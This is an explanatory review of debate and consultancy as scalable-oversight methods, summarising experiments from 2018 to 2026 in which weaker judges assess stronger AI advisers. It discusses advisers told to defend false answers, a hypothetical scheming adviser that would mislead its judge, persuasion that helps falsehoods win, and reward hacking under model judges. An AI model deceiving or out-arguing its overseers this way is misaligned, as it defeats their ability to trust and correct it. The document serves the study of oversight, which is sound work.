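# Consultancy and Debate as Ways to Oversee Stronger AI Models: How They Differ and What Each Demands of the Models

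## How a consultancy and a debate are run

Consultancy and debate are two procedures for getting true answers from AI models that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks them. Both are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can judge or train a more capable AI system. In each procedure, a judge, either a person or a weaker model, hears arguments about a question and decides which answer is right. The stronger models that make these arguments are called advisers. In a consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser that argues for one answer, while in a debate two advisers argue against each other.

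Developers train language models partly by rewarding the outputs that a rater prefers, and this works only as far as the rater can tell good from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot do but can recognise when done well. Harder tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so the rewards stop favouring true answers over answers that only look true. By 2026 the rater is often a model as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to let the previous generation of a model judge the next one during training, which deliberately gives the weaker model control of the rewards. The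 difficulty also arises outside training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's reply is roughly in the position of a consultancy's judge.

To remedy this, Irving and his co-authors proposed training a second model to point out flaws in the first one's answer. If the judge cannot tell whether a flaw is real, the first model replies, and so on, until the two disagree about something small enough for the judge to settle. In their zero-sum game, both models see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left for experiments to test. In this original version, the models chose their own answers and could even agree, which many later experiments did not allow.

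Consultancy was introduced five years later as a comparison for debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) described it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people score or rank highly. If those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. A model trained this way might mislead people only occasionally, but in a consultancy the experimenters ensure that it happens by telling the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time.

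### One match of each

The 2023 experiment used questions about science-fiction short stories of roughly 28,000 characters. Each question had two candidate answers, one of them correct. The advisers, who in most matches were members of a university debating team, read the story, but the judge never saw it. General knowledge didn't help the judge because the stories were fiction.

1. The experimenters gave each adviser one of the two answers at random.
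2. The judge read the question and wrote down how probable each answer seemed.
3. Both advisers wrote opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
4. The judge and the two advisers then took turns. An adviser had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be word-for-word quotation from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew that those words at least were genuine.
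5. On its own turns the judge could ask questions or say which point still needed proof. It also revised its probabilities, and the advisers could see them.
6. The judge ended the match when it chose. Its last probabilities were the verdict.

The scoring gave everyone a reason to play seriously. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before any deduction, a judge scored 0 for full confidence in the right answer, −1 for an even split, and below −4 for giving the right answer 5%. The penalty for extra rounds kept the judge from prolonging the match until the advisers had quoted most of the story. Each adviser's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that adviser's answer.

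For a consultancy, the experimenters removed one adviser and changed little else. A coin toss decided which answer the remaining adviser had to defend. The judge saw both answers and knew that the adviser might be defending the wrong one. The judge and adviser took turns until the judge ended the exchange. The experimenters doubled the adviser's limits to 1,500 characters and 500 characters of quotation, so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate.

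Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, adapted these rules for language models as advisers. Every match lasted three rounds. Each of the two debaters had 150 words per round and a consultant had 300, so both formats allowed 900 words in total. The caps mattered because model judges favoured longer arguments, even weaker ones. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified. The advisers also had a private scratchpad. In a consultancy the judge asked questions between rounds, while in an ordinary debate it only read the transcript at the end. Instead of tossing a coin, the researchers ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so that the consultant argued for the wrong answer in exactly half the matches.

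### The variants

Later experiments changed who chooses the answers and what the judge has to decide.

| Procedure | Advisers | Where the answers come from | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | None | The question itself | Answers alone |
| Assigned consultancy | One | The experimenter picks, wrongly half the time | Questions the adviser, then chooses an answer |
| Open consultancy | One | The adviser defends the answer it would itself choose | Questions the adviser, then chooses an answer |
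| Debate | Two | The experimenter assigns opposing answers | Reads both sides, then chooses |
| Interactive debate | Two | The experimenter assigns opposing answers | Also comments or asks questions between rounds |
| Open debate | Two | One adviser chooses; its opponent gets the other answer | Reads both sides, then chooses |
| Proposer-critic debate | Two | One adviser works out an answer; the other assesses it | Accepts or rejects that one answer |

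Fabien Roger introduced open consultancy in *Open consultancy* (2024) and thought the assigned version made needlessly weak use of an adviser. Roger argued that training could justify letting even an untrustworthy model pick its side. If the developer rewards the adviser for convincing the judge, and if the truth is easier to argue for, the adviser does best by choosing the truth. One of the researchers who had used the even split replied that it served a different purpose. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing with it, and the experimenter learns nothing about whether the procedure improves the judge's own judgment.

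Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested open consultancy and added open debate so that the two procedures could be compared on equal terms. They also had the judge answer questions directly, and where the task had a source text, they did this both with and without the text. The judge's accuracy without the text is a floor that any useful procedure should beat, and its accuracy with the text is roughly a ceiling.

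In proposer-critic debate, the second adviser is free to agree with the first. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model write and defend a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, while a critic declared before any speeches whether it thought the solution was correct. Both could win, since both could be right. They also ran a shorter version without rebuttals, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, also avoided assigning positions. They put questions about images to pairs of models and held debates only on the questions where the two models gave different answers (the disagreement set), with each model defending its own answer.

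Another variant, double consultancy, is among the baselines that *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews. The judge hears a consultant for each answer, but neither consultant responds to the other. Comparing double consultancy with debate is useful because both give the judge a case for each side, but only debate adds a reply to each case.

Researchers also use "debate" for a different method, usually called multi-agent debate, in which several models read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and settle on a consensus or a majority vote. The aim is a better answer than one model would give alone. There is no outside judge, and no weaker party supervises a stronger one. A majority that shares a mistake will outvote any model that noticed it, so success in these discussions is not evidence that a weak judge can oversee strong advisers.

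### Counting helmets

In an invented example, a judge must count the people wearing helmets in a photograph. The judge is blind, meaning that it handles only text and has to rely on what advisers say about the image. The photograph shows five cyclists at a crossing. Three wear helmets, one red, one white and one black. A fourth, on the far left, wears a grey knitted cap, and the fifth is bareheaded. One adviser argues for the correct answer, three, and another argues for four.

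A debate can follow the rules that Adhikari and Lapata used. Each adviser first writes a description of the image, and then the advisers argue for two rounds. The judge lists each adviser's claims, rates them for relevance, plausibility and detail, and checks them against that adviser's own description.

In the consultancy where the adviser defends the answer four, it describes five cyclists, four of them in helmets, and calls the grey helmet smooth and rounded. When the judge asks how it knows that all four are helmets, the adviser replies that they are rigid and sit low on the forehead. When the judge asks about chin straps, the adviser says that three are visible and that the fourth is covered by the rider's collar, on the cyclist in the grey helmet. Every reply is plausible and none contradicts another, so the judge accepts four. The judge might have caught the error by asking about the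 surface of the grey object, but it had no reason to suspect that object more than the other three, and the adviser could have lied about the surface too.

In a debate, the adviser defending three can go straight to the grey object and argue that it is a woollen cap, with ribs running down to a folded edge. The judge now knows that the advisers agree about three helmets and disagree only about this object. The adviser defending four has to explain the ribs, and argues that they are ventilation slots. The judge notices that this adviser had described the object as smooth, and chooses three.

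The liar in the helmet case was careless. A more careful one would have denied that there were any ribs, leaving the judge with one adviser's word against the other's. Evidence that neither side can fake helps in such cases. Irving and his co-authors sketched a game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog in which each adviser may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In the helmet case, a small patch of the photograph showing wool would have settled the argument, but Adhikari and Lapata's blind judge had only descriptions. Verified quotations provide this kind of evidence in the story experiments. Irving and his co-authors also noted that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody can ever show the judge the coin.

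### What the judge lacks

The helmet judge could count correctly if it saw the photograph. It faces an information gap, meaning that the advisers have a source the judge lacks. In 2018 this setup was partly a stopgap. Few AI systems were better than people at anything worth debating, so Irving and his co-authors replaced an adviser that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". In their one experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were drawn at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the two programs first declared their digits and then took turns picking the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Khan and colleagues' story experiments also have an information gap.

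Another handicap is an ability gap, where the judge sees everything the advisers see but reasons about it less well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) included tasks with this gap in mathematics, logic and other subjects, and Elasky and colleagues used only such tasks. In one of their pairings, the adviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles on its own, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, created a gap in tools by giving the adviser a calculator that the judge did not have.

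This distinction affects how to interpret the experiments. An information gap closes once the judge sees the right passage or part of an image, so an adviser can do much of its work by pointing to it. Handing over a document doesn't close an ability gap, so the adviser has to break the problem into steps the judge can check for itself. A procedure that is good at bringing out hidden evidence may not be good at this.

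### Winning and being right

Two numbers summarize a series of matches. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge ends up answering correctly. An adviser's win rate is the share of matches in which the judge accepts that adviser's answer. In an assigned consultancy, one can rise while the other falls.

Let *a* be the probability that the judge sides with the consultant when the consultant is right, and *b* the probability that it does so when the consultant is wrong. There are two answers, so rejecting one means choosing the other. The judge can be correct in two ways: by accepting a consultant that is right, or by rejecting one that is wrong. Each kind of consultant turns up in half the matches, so

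accuracy = *a*/2 + (1 − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

win rate = *a*/2 + *b*/2 = (*a* + *b*)/2

Accuracy depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, and the win rate depends on their sum. For example, a consultant might defend the true count of cyclists in 50 of 100 photographs and a false count in the other 50.

| | *a* | *b* | Matches won | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain consultant | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60 | 70 |
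| More persuasive consultant | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80 | 60 |

The persuasive consultant convinces the judge of five more true counts and fifteen more false ones, so it wins 80 matches instead of 60, but the number of correct verdicts falls from 70 to 60.

A more persuasive consultant does not always make the judge less accurate. A consultant with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.45 also wins more often than the plain one, 70 matches in 100, but the judge is right in 75 of the 100. The effect on accuracy depends on whether new skill helps the consultant more when it argues for the false answer than when it argues for the true one, which only an experiment can show. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy fell as their consultants became more persuasive. In any case, a high win rate limits accuracy. If the judge never errs, the consultant wins exactly half its matches. Above one half, accuracy can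 be at most 1.5 minus the win rate, so the judge is at most 70% accurate when the consultant wins 80% of its matches, and 50% accurate when the consultant always wins.

The formula fits the results of Michael and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-4 as a consultant. Judges sided with the model 74% of the time when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. From these figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 80%, which is what they reported, and a win rate of only 44%.

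In an open consultancy, the adviser's own rate of being right replaces the halves in the formula. Sudhir and colleagues stress that *a* and *b* in a consultancy belong to two separate matches, one in which the adviser argues for the truth and one in which it argues for the falsehood. They need not add up to one, because the judge may find both cases convincing. In a debate between two copies of the same model, speaking simultaneously, both cases appear in one transcript and the judge can accept only one. Then *b* equals 1 − *a*, and the accuracy formula reduces to *a*, the win rate of the copy with the true answer. The two copies' win rates always average one half, however persuasive the model is, so extra persuasiveness can change accuracy only by helping one side more than the other.

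## The case for debate: an opponent exposes what a lone adviser can hide

Supporters of debate expect that making both advisers more persuasive will help the one with the true answer more, because they believe lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false account consistent with every fact that may come up, while an opponent who knows the facts needs to find only one inconsistency.

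Irving and colleagues concluded that, if they are right about lies, two models trained to beat each other should settle into an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone, in which both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In their example, two advisers recommend a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can easily weigh the point once somebody raises it. Most of the considerations for and against each place never come up, but the judge can do without them because an adviser with a better argument would have used it.

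By the same reasoning, the judge can learn from what an adviser leaves unchallenged. In the game about a hidden photograph, where each adviser may reveal one pixel, Alice can say that a pixel is green without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he leaves it hidden, the judge has good reason to believe her. The judge has no such reason to believe a lone consultant who says the same thing, because nobody in the conversation would have corrected a lie. This works only if the opponent can spot the lie and make the judge see it.

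### What a judge could check in principle

Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, to estimate how many more kinds of questions a judge could decide with an opponent's help. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the advisers unlimited computing power.

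A driver has to visit 30 towns and return home, and a judge wants to know whether any possible tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. The judge has no time to try all of the more than 10³⁰ tours, but a single adviser can settle the question by writing down a tour of 940 kilometres, whose length the judge adds up. Such a tour is called a certificate, and the class NP consists of the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a polynomial-time judge can check.

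To confirm that the shortest tour is exactly 940 kilometres long, the judge needs more than the certificate, which proves that a tour of that length exists but not that there is no shorter one. If a shorter tour exists, an opponent can write it down and the judge can add up its length too. If even an opponent with unlimited computing power can't produce one, there is no shorter tour. With this one rebuttal, the judge can decide questions of the form "is there an *x* that no *y* defeats?", which make up the class Σ₂P, one level above NP. Each further turn adds a level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

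| What the advisers do | What the judge can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | whether *H*(*q*) is true | P |
| One adviser offers *x* | whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true | NP |
| An opponent answers with *y* | whether some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| They take many turns | whether there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂, and so on | PSPACE |

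Here *q* is the question and *H* is the check the judge carries out. Most theorists believe each class is larger than the one above it, though this is still unproved for P and NP.

Irving and his co-authors used prime counting to illustrate what extra turns can do. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules, she must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

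1. Alice says that there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Her first number is right, so Bob disputes the upper half.
2. She says that there is one from 8 to 11 and that there are two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes 12 to 15.
3. She says that there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes 14 to 15.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

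The judge has checked four additions and one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, Alice would need only 30 splits. The judge could also ask a lone adviser to split its count, but would not know which half to examine. Alice's lie can be traced to a single number, so a judge that chose halves at random would find it one time in 16, or about one time in a billion in the larger range.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that, by a theorem from 1992, a polynomial-time judge who asks random questions can check any PSPACE claim made by one untrusted adviser. Complexity classes alone therefore give debate no advantage. But the theorem fails when the problem depends on a black box, something that returns answers although nobody can write down how it reaches them. Human judgment about the wording of a contract is an example.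 The paper proves that, under its assumptions, two competing advisers can still establish the result of any polynomial-time computation in such cases, while the judge consults human judgment only a fixed number of times. A rater could then check a contract of any length by reading a few of its sentences.

Debate's theoretical advantage has since narrowed. In 2026 Chen and colleagues constructed protocols in which a lone adviser can convince a judge even when the computation calls on human judgment, but they work only for computations with a special structure. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that these include computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong.

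The 2018 theorem also assumes optimal play. Bob must always know which half of the range contains the lie, and finding out may take more computation than any real model can perform. The theorem further assumes a judge limited only by computing power, who never misreads a statement and has no prior opinions. Irving and his co-authors called their complexity results "analogies only" and worried, among other things, that people might believe whatever they want to hear.

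Theorists have since relaxed the demand for unlimited computing power. In the 2023 protocols, an honest adviser needs only polynomial computation to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step against the ones it relies on. If the calculation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

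Li and colleagues deal with claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers support it, and Alice claims that two thirds do. If there is no majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random, which gives him at least a one in four chance of catching a lie, and he is likely to catch one if he repeats this a few times. If Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and the rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues proved that under these rules honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Without such a restriction, a liar could build a long argument whose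 flaw the opponent cannot find. All these protocols still assume that the human answers each small question correctly, so they leave open how debate works with judges who make mistakes.

### Human advisers in 2023

Michael and colleagues tested the idea in their story experiment, with people as judges and skilled human debaters standing in for future models. The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, including some in which GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

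| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 |

With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the formats were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Judges also needed fewer rounds in debates, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how sure judges were and how often they were right.

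This is moderate evidence. The researchers added consultancy only in June, when much of the work on debate was already done, so the two formats had different mixes of participants. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.0487, just under the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

Their records of errors support the argument about opponents more directly. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant, when asked for evidence for the other answer, could just say that the story contained none. The judge had no way to check this, whereas an opponent in a debate would have quoted the evidence.

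Consultants also quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters together, yet their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges distrusted a consultant's claims and counted only direct evidence, whereas in a debate a claim became more credible when the opponent could not refute it. The judges' scores fit this explanation. A judge who declared an even split at the start and stopped would have scored −1 under the scoring rule. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so on average a consultancy was not worth the time it took.

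The debates that misled judges had different faults. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of these mistakes, and more skilled consultants to hide evidence better. But each format produced only about two dozen mistaken verdicts, and more skilled debaters can also be better at lying.

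With GPT-4 as adviser, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly. GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one, apparently because they could catch its lies but could never be quite sure it was honest. An opponent adds little when the judge can catch the lies alone. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the human advisers did, and in debates 35% of its quotations repeated earlier ones, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

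Accuracy in debate was higher with human advisers than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), while accuracy in consultancy was lower (74% versus 80%). Supporters of debate had hoped for this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

### More persuasive models in 2024

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story questions but varied the advisers' skill. In their main comparison, the adviser was the most persuasive version of GPT-4-Turbo. Across 21 human judges and 47 questions, accuracy was 60% when judges saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Debate's lead held whether the judges took part in the conversation (p = 0.048) or only read the transcript (p = 0.001). When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, its accuracy was 48% alone, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate.

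The human judges' mistakes resembled those of 2023. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get a consultant defending the wrong answer to reveal the key evidence. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

To make an adviser more persuasive without retraining it, the researchers used best-of-*N* selection. The adviser writes *N* versions of an argument (16, for example), and another model, prompted to choose as a judge would, picks the most persuasive one. This second model cannot see the story, so it selects for persuasiveness whether or not the argument is true.

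The researchers then ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this selection or with a step in which the adviser revised its argument after criticism. They measured persuasiveness by Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set plain Claude 2.1's rating to zero. With best-of-16 selection, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo −60. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should beat GPT-3.5-Turbo about 76% of the time.

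The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending the right answer and for defending the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. The researchers then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge was right, and this held for three different judge models.

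In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell with more selection. Consultants won more often, but accuracy fell because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because developers had already trained the models to be helpful and honest, so the models argued well for true answers from the start and had more room to improve at defending false ones.

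This is the best experimental support for debate in these early studies. Extra persuasiveness shrank the advantage of true answers in consultancy but increased it in debate. If honesty training alone explained that advantage, we would expect it to shrink in both formats. The main difference was that debate included an opponent who had read the story and could answer the lie. But selecting among sixteen attempts is mild pressure compared with training a model to win. Khan and colleagues left open whether debate would work with models disposed to deceive. In their experiments, models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, until the researchers changed the prompts and chose more plausible wrong answers.

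### The short debates that failed

Before these positive results, two experiments on the same kind of story questions had found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer and to pick out supporting extracts. The judges had 90 seconds, in which they could also look at the whole story. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The researchers thought the arguments might have failed because each writer made a case without seeing the other's, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false one.

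Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this explanation the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They added a written rebuttal to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and the extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These results give no sign that the arguments helped, though the differences are too small to show that they did harm.

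At face value, this counts against the claim that refutation exposes lies. Michael and colleagues pointed to differences in their own design. Their debates could always go on for another round, so debaters had to be ready to defend whatever they said. Their judges could ask questions and never saw the story, whereas the judges in 2022 could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

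Later results make two of these explanations less likely. Khan and colleagues' debates were fixed at three rounds and still helped, and their human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. With model judges, accuracy was highest after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports no difference in accuracy between one-turn and two-turn debates. That leaves the hidden story as the most plausible reason the later debates succeeded. If so, these experiments barely test the complexity argument, in which a judge gains power from a long exchange that narrows a dispute step by step. Most of the gain may have come from an opponent who could show the judge the right passage.

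### Debates without a secret story

If debate helps mainly because one side can quote a document the judge has not seen, it may be useless when the judge has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues' tests make this a serious objection. When they removed the software that verified quotations, model judges became less accurate, because an adviser could invent a story to fit the wrong answer. When they allowed only quotations and no arguments, accuracy was higher than with both, so in this setting the advisers' own words helped the liar more than the honest side. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that debate gave no consistent benefit over direct answering when the judge could see everything the advisers saw.

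In a later study of a different kind of question, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Unlike the readers of an unknown story, these judges knew the subject and had opinions on it, though the advisers still had more information because they had reference sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, while after a consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Of the judges who began with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only 49% still had it at the end. For the sceptical group alone, debate's lead over consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

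Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 argued from its own knowledge about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate can therefore help people even without a hidden text. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the debate judges happened to start with lower accuracy. They were also still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debates.

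Model judges gained less. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

Carro and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In some runs, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. A copy that was alone in having the right answer gave way to the other two 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models. The judges had been told beforehand what to believe about the topic, and none was trying to expose a liar, so their behaviour is better evidence about how readily similar models conform to a majority than about whether an informed opponent can refute a lie.

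## The case that consultancy has been tested unfairly

In most of these comparisons, the experimenters told the consultant to defend a false answer half the time. In ordinary use, a model normally defends the answer it would give anyway, and a capable model's answer is right more often than not. Critics therefore object that debate has outperformed a form of consultancy nobody would want to use.

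Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time can by itself produce a poor score. A judge that always believes its consultant will be right in exactly half of these consultancies, however much the consultant knows. Khan and colleagues' model judge trusted its consultants too readily and scored 54%, and the even split may explain part of why it did worse than with debate. Sudhir and colleagues compare the usual finding that debate beats consultancy to finding that a judge does better when it always hears both sides than when it hears only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who ran such comparisons themselves, concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

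### Letting the adviser choose

Fabien Roger's alternative in *Open consultancy* is mainly a way of training the adviser:

1. The adviser picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. A judge who knows less reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
4. The developer uses that estimate as the adviser's reward.

After training, the developer takes whichever answer the adviser picks. The judge is no longer needed, because its influence has already shaped how the adviser behaves. Roger notes that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is already close to this, so open consultancy is also roughly the baseline that debate would have to beat in practice.

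Roger wanted the method to work even on a scheming adviser, one that hides its own aims and would mislead the judge if it could. Let *T* be how convincing the adviser's best case for the true answer is, and *F* the same for the false answer. Training can force such an adviser to pick the true answer only if *T* is greater than *F*. Assigned consultancy beats guessing only under the same condition, and it also needs a judge who knows how convincing a true case normally sounds, since the judge sees only one case. When *T* and *F* are equal, a hostile adviser can pick the false answer every time, while random assignment would still leave the judge right half the time. Roger doesn't consider this much of a loss, because anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of asking an AI.

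Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate. Suppose a judge gives true cases an average score of 0.1 and false ones −0.1, but luck gives each score a standard deviation of 1. If a debate goes to whichever case scores higher, the true answer wins only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the luck still scores slightly higher on average by choosing the true answer, so after enough training to average out the noise, it always does.

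In another of Roger's examples, the question needs a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. An adviser that can choose its side can do the calculation in front of the judge and then commit to the result. An adviser with an assigned side has a reason to avoid this, because half the time the calculation would refute the answer it has to defend. Roger estimated a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the story questions, and a 50% chance on a set of very hard science questions.

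Akbir Khan, who had led the 2024 story experiments, objected to treating *T* and *F* as fixed. A good consultant can write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who cannot follow the algebra may accept either one if shown only that one. In a debate, the judge can accept only one, and each side's criticism of the other helps it choose. *T* may therefore exceed *F* in a debate but not in a consultancy, where Roger's method requires it to. If false cases are the more convincing ones, letting a schemer choose its side is worse than assigning the side by coin toss, since the schemer will argue the false side whenever it can. Roger agreed that, with very intelligent AIs, open consultancy would probably do worse than debate, but thought only experiments could show when and on what tasks this begins to matter.

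Another of the debate researchers pointed out that choosing sides isn't unique to consultancy. A model trained by debate would also learn to argue for the answer it expected to win with. A fair test would therefore compare open consultancy with open debate.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, as part of a much larger set of experiments. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks were like the story experiments, with a text that only the advisers could read. Five were "closed", meaning the judge saw everything the advisers saw. These covered school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, general exam questions and graduate-level science. The ninth used college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the adviser in the main comparisons. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini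 Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the only judge that could handle images.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of question. Against a judge answering alone, without any hidden text, the results were mixed.

| Type of question | Debate compared with direct answering | Adviser's own choice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B | 88% |
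| Closed | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for the other two | 84% |
| Images | No clear difference (p = 0.11) | 71% |

Even on text extraction, every judge did best when it read the text itself. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the results for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 on closed tasks are weak evidence about oversight. Gemma was probably too weak to benefit much from any arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. The other two judges were weaker than the advisers but still competent, and they gained little or nothing from debate when no text was hidden. Debate can therefore beat assigned consultancy without helping the judge at all, which is a large part of the critics' complaint.

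In the closed tasks, judges made some mistakes that no opponent could have prevented. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

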